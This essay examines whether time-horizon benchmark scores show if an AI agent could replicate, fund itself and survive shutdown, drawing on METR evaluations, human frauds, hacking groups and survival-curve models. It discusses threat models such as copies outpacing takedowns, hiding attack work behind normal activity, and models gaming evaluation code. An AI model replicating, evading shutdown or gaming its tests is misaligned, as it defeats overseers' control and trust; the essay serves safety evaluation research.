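# What human covert enterprises reveal about the autonomy rogue AI replication needs

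## What are rogue replication and a time horizon?

Rogue replication is a scenario in AI safety research in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to act through software tools) acquire, keep and defend the resources they need to run and copy themselves without human control. To test fully whether a model could do this, an evaluator would have to let it try, which is undesirable. Some evaluators therefore rely on a proxy, the length of task the model can complete, measured in the working time a human expert would need. They reason that a model that fails at long tasks would also fail at a long project. How much does a model's ability to complete tasks of length L reveal about whether it can sustain itself?

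People have often built things that had to start small, fund themselves and, in many cases, stay hidden. Examples include frauds, ransomware groups, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and legal start-ups. These projects offer a check on how much autonomy rogue replication would need. Comparing them with an AI's abilities first requires some care with the terms "rogue replication" and "time horizon", because both are easy to misread.

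### Copying, earning and surviving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked out an early testable version of the idea under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, counted a system as capable of it to the extent that it could do four things by itself:

- earn an income, whether from freelancing or from cybercrime
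- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another

They deliberately left escape off the list. A system can meet their threshold without being able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control, because they wanted the threshold to be useful even after someone else has leaked or stolen the weights. The definition therefore covers what a model can do after escape, and the developer's security doesn't affect whether the model meets it.

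METR's later work uses the name rogue replication and puts more emphasis on keeping resources and evading shutdown. This addition matters because an agent could meet all four criteria on the 2023 list and still be shut down within two weeks because a cloud provider closed its account.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes an economic view of the same subject. The agent it describes need not be rogue, since someone might launch it on purpose, for profit or as an experiment, and leave it to run on its own. The agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it acquires, manages and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive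 capability means it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as its surroundings change.

Two of these come with a condition attached. For money, the agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op

The cost side includes running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. For persistence, new copies must appear faster than others take them down:

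λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Neither condition implies the other. An agent with a surplus still stops if it runs on only one host and that host switches it off, a weakness that Qu and colleagues call a choke point. An agent could also spread for a while without earning anything, by using computing power it never paid for.

It therefore helps to distinguish three abilities. Copying means getting a working instance of oneself onto another machine. Earning means bringing in at least enough money to cover one's running costs. Surviving means replacing losses as fast as they occur, for months or years, while other people try to cause more. An agent or organisation is *self-sustaining* if it can both earn and survive without a sponsor. Copying is much like the tasks that evaluators set because it is a technical job with an end point, whereas earning and surviving have none.

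Starting with few copies makes survival harder than the second inequality suggests. In the textbook model of random births and deaths, a lineage that starts with one copy and makes new copies twice as fast as it loses them still dies out half the time, because the first copy may be lost before it makes a second. Starting with ten copies reduces the chance of extinction to about one in a thousand. This assumes that takedowns are independent, so the estimate would not hold if a provider removed every copy at once.

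### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, or at some other stated rate. Kwa, West and colleagues built the measure in three steps in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first timed how long people took to do tasks. The suite had 170 tasks, nearly all of them software work, ranging from about one second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names took a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the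 geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts (an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt). The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated them.

Next, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. They write it in terms of logarithms, but it rearranges to

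p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t the length of the task, T the 50% horizon and b the steepness. When t equals T the fraction t/T is 1, so p is one half whatever b may be. A larger b means that success falls away more sharply as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/T)^b = 1/4, and so

t = T / 4^(1/b)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between roughly 0.8 and 1. For example, METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio is about 5.5, so b is about 0.8.

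These two numbers determine the rest of the curve, which declines gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5's predicted success rate is about 26% on an eight-hour task and about 9% on a forty-hour one. By the same calculation, it would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of under four minutes, but Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence.

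A 50% time horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of a given length, and its success rate can vary widely between those tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. If an agent must get past a particular obstacle to keep running, which third that obstacle falls into matters more than the average.

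The fitted curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

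### What the number does not measure

A time horizon measures task difficulty in hours, not how long an agent can run. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a "two-hour task" in twenty minutes. An agent might also run for a month without doing anything harder than a ten-minute task.

The hours in a time horizon are also those that a skilled newcomer with little or no context would need. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of an insider's work. This difference matters when comparing a horizon with the hours that an experienced fraudster or founder puts in.

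METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal that a program can check. Agents do worse where feedback is poor or where they must seek out information they haven't been given, and an agent trying to earn money would meet such conditions constantly. The technical side of copying closely resembles METR's tasks. Earning money is mostly unlike them, and surviving against people who are trying to shut the agent down is even less like them.

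### Current horizons

Published time horizons have risen so fast that the task suite can no longer measure them reliably. In early 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite had few very long tasks and the model had solved nearly all the tasks in it.

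On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. They were unreliable because the suite had few long tasks. When METR (2026) announced the suite that January, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. Cheating also makes results on long tasks less reliable. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

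METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the news site The Information, the main findings are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about seven to ten hours at 80%.

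The one-week figure is not very firm, because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times carried through. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to 40 hours, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single point on it, which makes it hard to justify a threshold at a particular number of hours.

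The longer tasks also raised harder questions about judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met the standard for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

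Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those multiples deserve some caution because Naam, an investor, had to derive the METR horizons by converting scores from a separate capability index. The direction of the gap agrees with what METR found on messier tasks.

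### Three ways to measure how long a project is

A time horizon is measured in hours, so it is natural to compare it with the length of real projects, but "length" can mean at least three things. For example, a kitchen refit might take ten weeks, much of it spent waiting for a delivery. Those ten weeks are its *calendar time*, the time from start to finish. The plumber, electrician, tiler and fitter might work about 160 hours between them, which is its *labour time*, the total hours everyone works on the project.

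Most of those hours divide easily, because the tiler can do a good job without knowing what the electrician did behind the wall. Fitting the cabinets and worktop is harder to divide, because the walls are crooked, each cut depends on how the last piece sat, and anyone who took over halfway would have to measure everything again. Suppose the fitting takes 12 hours. It is the refit's *longest indivisible task*, meaning the longest piece of work that can't be split among people who lack the context of the rest.

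The 12 hours come closest of the three to what a time horizon measures, because METR does not count many separate short jobs as one long task. The ten weeks and the 160 hours can grow a great deal while the 12 hours stay the same. For example, a fraud with a calendar time of ten years may never have involved a task that took anyone longer than an afternoon.

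## Why would task length say anything about self-sustaining AI?

In November 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, or anything OpenAI might build over the next six months could carry out rogue replication. METR measured the model's time horizon, projected how far horizons might rise, and judged that even the projected figure fell short of what rogue replication would take. METR published each step, so readers can follow how an evaluator gets from a task length to a statement about risk.

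### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That was slightly above GPT-5's horizon and fitted the existing trend.

METR then estimated how good OpenAI's models might be by April 2026. It resampled its results many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models in-house before the release. For each future date it kept the 97.5th percentile, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded. This worst case came to 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and it took 20 hours as its upper bound. In setting this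 bound, METR assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large jump in computing power. It also relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI, which outsiders can't check.

METR then judged that a 20-hour horizon was still below what rogue replication needs. A rogue agent would be trying to avoid detection by police and fraud-prevention teams, which METR expected to require much more complex operations and much greater reliability. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks. Agents also did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025 METR had also found little or no productivity gain when experienced open-source developers used AI tools.

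METR checked whether it had underestimated the model. Counting the model's cheating as success and dropping seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. On two software projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, the model and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts. These checks support the 2h42m figure and, less directly, the 20-hour bound, but not the threshold, because METR had no self-sustaining agent whose horizon it could measure.

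METR's examples of 20-hour tasks show how much the last step depends on judgement. They include rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it, writing a solver for a variant of tic-tac-toe, and setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails. A self-sustaining AI might well need to do the third, but METR had not built that task and described it as hypothetical. The two game tasks have little to do with earning money or evading shutdown.

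### Where the figure of "weeks" comes from

METR's assessment gives no number for the time horizon that rogue replication would need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of risks from AI, compares GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with an "estimated weeks-long capability threshold" for autonomous replication, and cites METR for the threshold. It does not specify whether the weeks are working time or calendar time, or what success rate the threshold assumes. If "weeks-long" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, GPT-5 fell short by a factor of 35, or about five doublings.

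A 2026 report uses a similar figure, defining highly autonomous cyber agents partly by their ability to run complex attacks over weeks to months without continuous human oversight. Because this is a definition, it isn't evidence that an agent limited to shorter tasks couldn't support itself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, comes closest to a general statement. According to the report, loss of control would probably require AI systems to operate by themselves for long periods while carrying out complex plans, and long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The report also found that time horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

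This reasoning shifts from calendar time to task difficulty. These are different but probably related, since agents that lose track of their progress would struggle with both. The report's description of agents was also soon out of date. Nine months later, METR's time horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week.

### The argument in numbered form

Put together, these claims make an argument that nobody quoted above has stated in full:

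1. To sustain itself, an AI must be able to complete some task of length L.
2. L is weeks or more of skilled human work.
3. Benchmark horizons overstate what a model can do in the real world.
4. Therefore a model whose measured horizon is well below L is safe on this count.

Premise 1 is about the longest indivisible task. METR's examples of work that divides easily are solving a thousand one-hour maths problems and searching ten million words for a few specific details. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Premise 1 therefore holds only if a self-sustaining project includes a task like this debugging.

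Human covert enterprises are useful evidence because they have had to earn money and avoid shutdown at the same time. A single fraud that ran for years on tasks of a few hours each would disprove the claim that such projects always need a long task. Finding a month-long task in each of ten frauds wouldn't prove the claim, because an eleventh might have managed without one. Evidence about people also has to be adjusted before it applies to an AI, which has different costs and advantages.

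Premise 2 is a claim about the size of L, so the evidence for it has to be measured in hours. The useful facts are how long enterprises lasted, how many people worked on them, and above all how much of the work one person had to do from start to finish.

Evaluating Premise 3 requires comparing benchmark scores with results elsewhere, and human history provides little evidence for this. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly. An agent that must open accounts and deal with customers would do a lot of visual computer work. Those measurements come from older models, though, and screen use has also been improving.

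More recent figures also show a large gap. Naam estimated that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. By the same comparison, OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI implied about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes. There are doubts about how Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure, but only a very large error could explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

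Some errors instead make AI horizons look too short. Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for those attempts, AI horizons rose by 28–47%. That increase is small compared with the gap Naam describes, but it means that a benchmark horizon is not a strict upper limit.

Horizons also may not predict earning power at all. METR's January note cites SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, where a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track hours of work, and the note's writer did not know why there was no correlation. If the result holds more widely, an agent with a short horizon might still find enough well-paid work it can do to cover its costs.

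### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In this argument, a horizon of L is a *necessary* condition for self-sustaining operation, meaning that no model can manage without it. It need not be a *sufficient* condition, so a model could have that horizon and still be unable to sustain itself.

METR's conclusion depends only on L being necessary. If it is, a model below L can't sustain itself, and evaluators don't need to test further. A model above L might still fail for many other reasons, such as being unable to pass an identity check. Crossing the threshold therefore removes a reason to be confident that a model is safe, without showing that it is dangerous.

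If evaluators treat L as necessary when a chain of short tasks would do, they clear a model that can sustain itself, and the developer may release it or guard its weights lightly. The error might come to light only once copies were running on machines the developer doesn't control, when it would be hard to reverse. If evaluators instead treat L as sufficient when it isn't, they raise a false alarm. The developer delays a useful product and pays for security it didn't need, and people may take the next warning less seriously. But the developer can end the delay and the extra security as soon as better evidence arrives. Because the first error is harder to reverse, evaluators have a reason to set L low when the evidence is poor.

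Even if the threshold is correct, "necessary" overstates the certainty, because the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and it can sometimes complete longer tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Putting its 50% and 80% horizons into METR's formula gives it roughly a 10% chance on a 40-hour task and a 6% chance on an 80-hour one. These figures are probably too high, because METR (2026) explained in March that its curve tends to be too shallow, as it is very sensitive to results on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, which would make success fall faster on long tasks. Still, even a 2% chance matters if someone can launch hundreds of copies and only one has to succeed, so "well below L" has to mean far enough below that repeated attempts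 don't make up the difference.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that state which capabilities would make them tighten their safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included replication in their early versions, but all three later removed it or gave it less weight.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The October 2024 revision replaced it with a checkpoint that a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

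OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave its highest autonomy rating to a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research categories, which it does not formally track. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version left that level out.

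Anthropic's checkpoint shows how quickly a threshold in hours can go out of date. If its two-to-eight-hour range is read as a 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 was within that range about a year after Anthropic adopted the checkpoint, and Opus 4.6 had exceeded it within 16 months of adoption.

The frameworks now put more emphasis on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The same logic applies to replication. Once a model may have crossed a threshold, the case for safety has to rest on other evidence. For this review, METR had extensive non-public data from Anthropic, which most outside evaluators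 do not get.

### When models exceed the measurable range

METR's projection held for the company it covered. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours, or 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article. Both figures are below the projected worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, though the second is only slightly below it.

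For Anthropic's Opus 4.6, however, the 95% confidence interval in February reached 66 hours. The top of that interval is the 97.5th percentile, the same level of caution that METR had used for its worst case. By that standard, Opus 4.6 was already far above 20 hours, before any allowance for future progress. METR's staff warned people not to rely on the number. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

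The argument works by showing that a model's horizon is below L, so it needs an upper bound on that horizon. Even without noise, a test suite gives only a lower bound when the model solves nearly everything in it. The Decoder reported that only five tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer. An evaluator could therefore conclude only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was probably more than 16 hours, which is compatible with 20 hours or with 200.

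That suite could never have measured a threshold of weeks, since METR's March 2026 note says it had no task longer than 30 hours. Even 20 hours was near the limit of what it could measure. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR had tested the suite's range by combining the best result of any agent on each task into one hypothetical agent. That agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could reasonably say in 2025 that models were far below 20 hours, but its tests could not have shown where between 20 hours and several weeks the danger begins.

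GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newer, longer tasks, twice the horizon that METR judged too short for rogue replication a year earlier. If L is 80 hours, one more doubling would reach it, which takes less than four months at the reported pace. METR may not be able to follow the trend much further in human hours. A contributor to the online discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought it plausible that METR's future methods would detect a tenfold speed-up in research but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours, or five working weeks. Many of the new methods would not use human hours at all.

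Evaluators could instead test the relevant abilities directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities that would come before a loss of control, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. Models have shown some of these abilities in experiments. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that by October 2026 agents had broken into and out of computer systems outside the laboratory, but full escape remained hypothetical. Direct tests avoid the need to choose L, but they are much better suited to copying than to earning or surviving, which might take months to observe and would require letting the agent deal with real customers and opponents.

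Evaluators can also keep the argument and rely more on premise 3. In its 2025 assessment, METR considered rogue replication unlikely even without the gap between benchmarks and reality, and very unlikely with it. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the argument would depend mostly on that gap. Suppose real-world horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, the smaller of Naam's two ratios for comparisons of the same model. Five doublings would close the gap, which would take about 18 months at the current pace if the ratio stays the same. Naam finds that the ratio has been growing, which would lengthen that time, but a gap that changes from month to month is a poor basis for a safety margin.

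L may be much longer than 80 hours, in which case even GPT-6 Astra is still well short of it. It is equally possible that L was never more than a few hours, and that models passed it some time ago but couldn't sustain themselves because they lacked something else. METR's measurements can't distinguish between these cases because they measure only what models can do, and L depends on what the project requires.

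## How does a project lasting months translate into a task length?

A project that took a gang a year contains a one-year task only if one person had to do a year of work that nobody else could have taken over. METR counts a piece of work as one task only if it "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". By that rule, METR's example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could take one each and finish within the hour. In its debugging example, each fix depends on the last, so extra people would mostly get in each other's way. METR made the same point in January 2026 when it described a horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning hours that have to come one after another.

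### A year's work and a week's task

Suppose five people spend twelve months running an online shop. Each works about 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 10,000 hours. They might spend 6,000 of those packing orders and answering customers, 2,500 finding and listing products, 1,000 on the accounts and 460 on odd jobs. No single task in this work takes longer than a day, and a stranger could do most of the tasks from a page of instructions. One of the five spends the remaining 40 hours moving the stock records and payments to new software, and has to work out how the old records fit together while doing it. That move is the shop's longest indivisible task, and it makes up 0.4% of the labour.

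An evaluator could take three thresholds from this shop: 10,000 hours of labour, 2,000 hours for a working year, or 40 hours for the longest indivisible task. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already close to the lowest, and at the reported pace of doubling, horizons would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months and 10,000 hours in about 29. The highest threshold is 250 times the lowest, a much larger gap than the factor of 2.3 by which the measurement error that ErnestScribbler examined could shift a horizon.

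The 40 hours are invented, and a real business might contain a much longer task. It is also unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean. METR points out that most human tasks of that length require collaboration, while its own tasks are self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job without that feedback. METR did not answer this in its note because at the time it had no tasks in which the agent exchanged messages with a person.

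### What makes work hard to divide

One obstacle is the context a worker builds up, which is presumably the main reason METR's own staff fixed its code so much faster than outside contractors did. Kwa and colleagues use one month, or 167 working hours, as a landmark for AI progress, partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. They suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon might pick up context as an employee does.

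In some work, each step also needs the result of the one before. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several kinds of task over 10,664 runs. Among the tasks that fed the model a stream of steps, success fell fastest on one where a single early mistake made every later step wrong, however well the model reasoned afterwards. Task structure seemed to matter almost as much as model capability. Dependence between steps limits how many people can work at once, but someone else may still be able to take over if they have the context they need. For example, one bricklayer can lay the first row of a wall and another can lay the second.

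The difficulty of decisions that constrain later ones is harder to express in hours. A founder might take an afternoon to sign a five-year lease or decide how to divide the company's shares, but doing either well means foreseeing problems that may not appear for years. A time horizon long enough for every job in a project could therefore still be weak evidence that the agent would make these decisions well.

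### Notes and handovers

Good notes can make a long task divisible. Suppose a 40-hour job is handed to a different person each day, and each person works eight hours. If the notes let each newcomer catch up in two hours, every day after the first yields six hours of progress, and the job finishes on the seventh day instead of the fifth. If catching up takes all eight hours, the job never gets beyond the first day's work. The length of the longest indivisible task in a project therefore depends partly on how well people write things down.

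An experiment with a small open AI model suggests that a fresh start can even help. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the model chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. A follow-up experiment traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, the error rate fell to that of a short chain.

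Zhao supplied a halfway value that was certain to be right. Real projects rarely offer that, and the next worker inherits any mistake in the notes. Arithmetic also needs very little context, since one number is enough to continue, whereas a salesperson taking over an unhappy customer needs to know what colleagues promised. Notes help least with binding decisions, because someone still has to make the decision well. In a covert enterprise, good notes can also be used as evidence against it.

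### State-linked hacking groups as a comparison

A forum study from 2023 used state-linked hacking groups to estimate how much work a large cyberattack would take an AI system. One example was the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which ran for about 14 months until its discovery in December 2020. Technology executives told a US Senate hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part, but the executives worked for companies the hackers had breached and so had a reason to exaggerate. The study instead assumed 200 people, each working the equivalent of eight 40-hour weeks, for a total of 64,000 hours. For attacks on high-value targets in general, it adopted a lower bound of 10,000 hours, based partly on its author's intuition about how long such groups take to assemble their computers.

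The study then converted labour time into calendar time with a formula:

calendar time = W / (N × V × F)

Here W is the labour required in human hours, N the number of copies of the AI, V their speed relative to a person, and F the share of their actions that go towards the attack. F is small when the AI must hide the attack behind its normal work. With W at 10,000 hours, 100 copies working at five times human speed and devoting 1% of their actions to the attack would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Ten copies under close supervision during training, devoting one action in 1,000, would need about 23 years. For a system that had escaped supervision F would be 1, and the same 100 copies would need 20 hours. (One of the study's own examples contains a slip: ten copies at ten times human speed and 1% would take 10,000 hours, not the 100 it lists.)

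The formula treats the 10,000 hours as if they were 10,000 separate one-hour maths problems. If D hours of the work must be done in sequence, the project takes at least D / (V × F), however many copies there are. For an escaped system at five times human speed, a 40-hour chain would take eight hours and a 2,000-hour chain about 17 days. Even a very long chain would cause only a modest delay if the AI could complete it.

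The study assumes that it could. Its imagined AI has roughly human skills, including long-term planning, which evaluators use a time horizon to test. The 10,000 hours are therefore an estimate of labour time, not evidence that the job contains a task lasting weeks. State-linked groups are also an imperfect comparison for a self-sustaining AI. They have a sponsor to fund them, and they attack some of the world's best-defended targets. A rogue AI would have to fund itself, but it could choose easier work.

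### An enterprise as a process

So far this has treated an enterprise as something that people finish, but nobody finishes a shop. The owners open it each morning until they go bankrupt, retire or get arrested. On this view, the question is how long the enterprise lasts before something ends it, and the useful measure is its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still running fails or is shut down. An enterprise with a constant hazard of 5.6% a month has an even chance of lasting a year. Its operators may never do anything difficult in that time, in which case there's no long task for a threshold to describe. (Having many copies changes the calculation, since the group can outlive any one of them.)

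The same mathematics can describe an agent's progress through a single task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the work. Its 50% horizon T is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

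Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that this is because long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The curve this implies fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

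People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes. Ord noted that pooling people of different abilities could also explain the result, since the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

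By February 2026 Ord had dropped the constant hazard, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which adds one parameter:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k equals 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

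### A month-long task for an agent with a 16-hour horizon

An agent's estimated chance of completing a task well beyond its horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, the most that METR's earlier task suite could measure reliably, and the task takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. On the half-life model, the agent has to survive ten half-lives, so its chance of success is about 0.1%. With k at 0.6, it has to survive the equivalent of about four half-lives (10^0.6), which raises the chance to about 6%. With k at 0.37, the equivalent is about 2.3 half-lives and the chance is about 20%. METR's logistic curve with b = 1 gives 1/(1 + 10), or 9%.

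| Curve, with a 16-hour horizon | 1 hour | 16 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 96% | 50% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 88% | 50% | 30% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (the human value) | 78% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| METR's logistic, b = 1 | 94% | 50% | 29% | 9% |

If the longest indivisible task in an enterprise takes a week (40 working hours), it doesn't much matter which curve is right. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the highest estimate of the success rate is about twice the lowest. If the task takes a month (160 hours), the highest estimate is about 200 times the lowest, and the estimates range from about one in a thousand to one in five.

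The order reverses for short tasks, where a low k means more failures. This matters if an enterprise is mostly a long series of small jobs. The curves differ more at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's type of curve.

The parameters are uncertain too. Hamilton's estimates of k for leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the chance on the 160-hour task drops to 0.4%. For METR's curve, Zhao fitted ten leading models and found values of b between about 0.6 and 1, which would give a chance of 9% to 20%. The top of that range is probably too high, because METR warns that its curves tend to be too shallow. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the four estimates in the last column become 6%, 20%, 31% and 20%.

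### Why the curves disagree

All four curves pass through 50% at 16 hours, because the horizon is defined as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. They differ in their assumptions about an agent that has already worked for 16 hours without failing. If the hazard is constant, the agent is as likely to fail in the next 16 hours as it was in the first 16, whereas if the hazard falls, it becomes less likely to fail as it goes on, perhaps because it has come to understand the problem.

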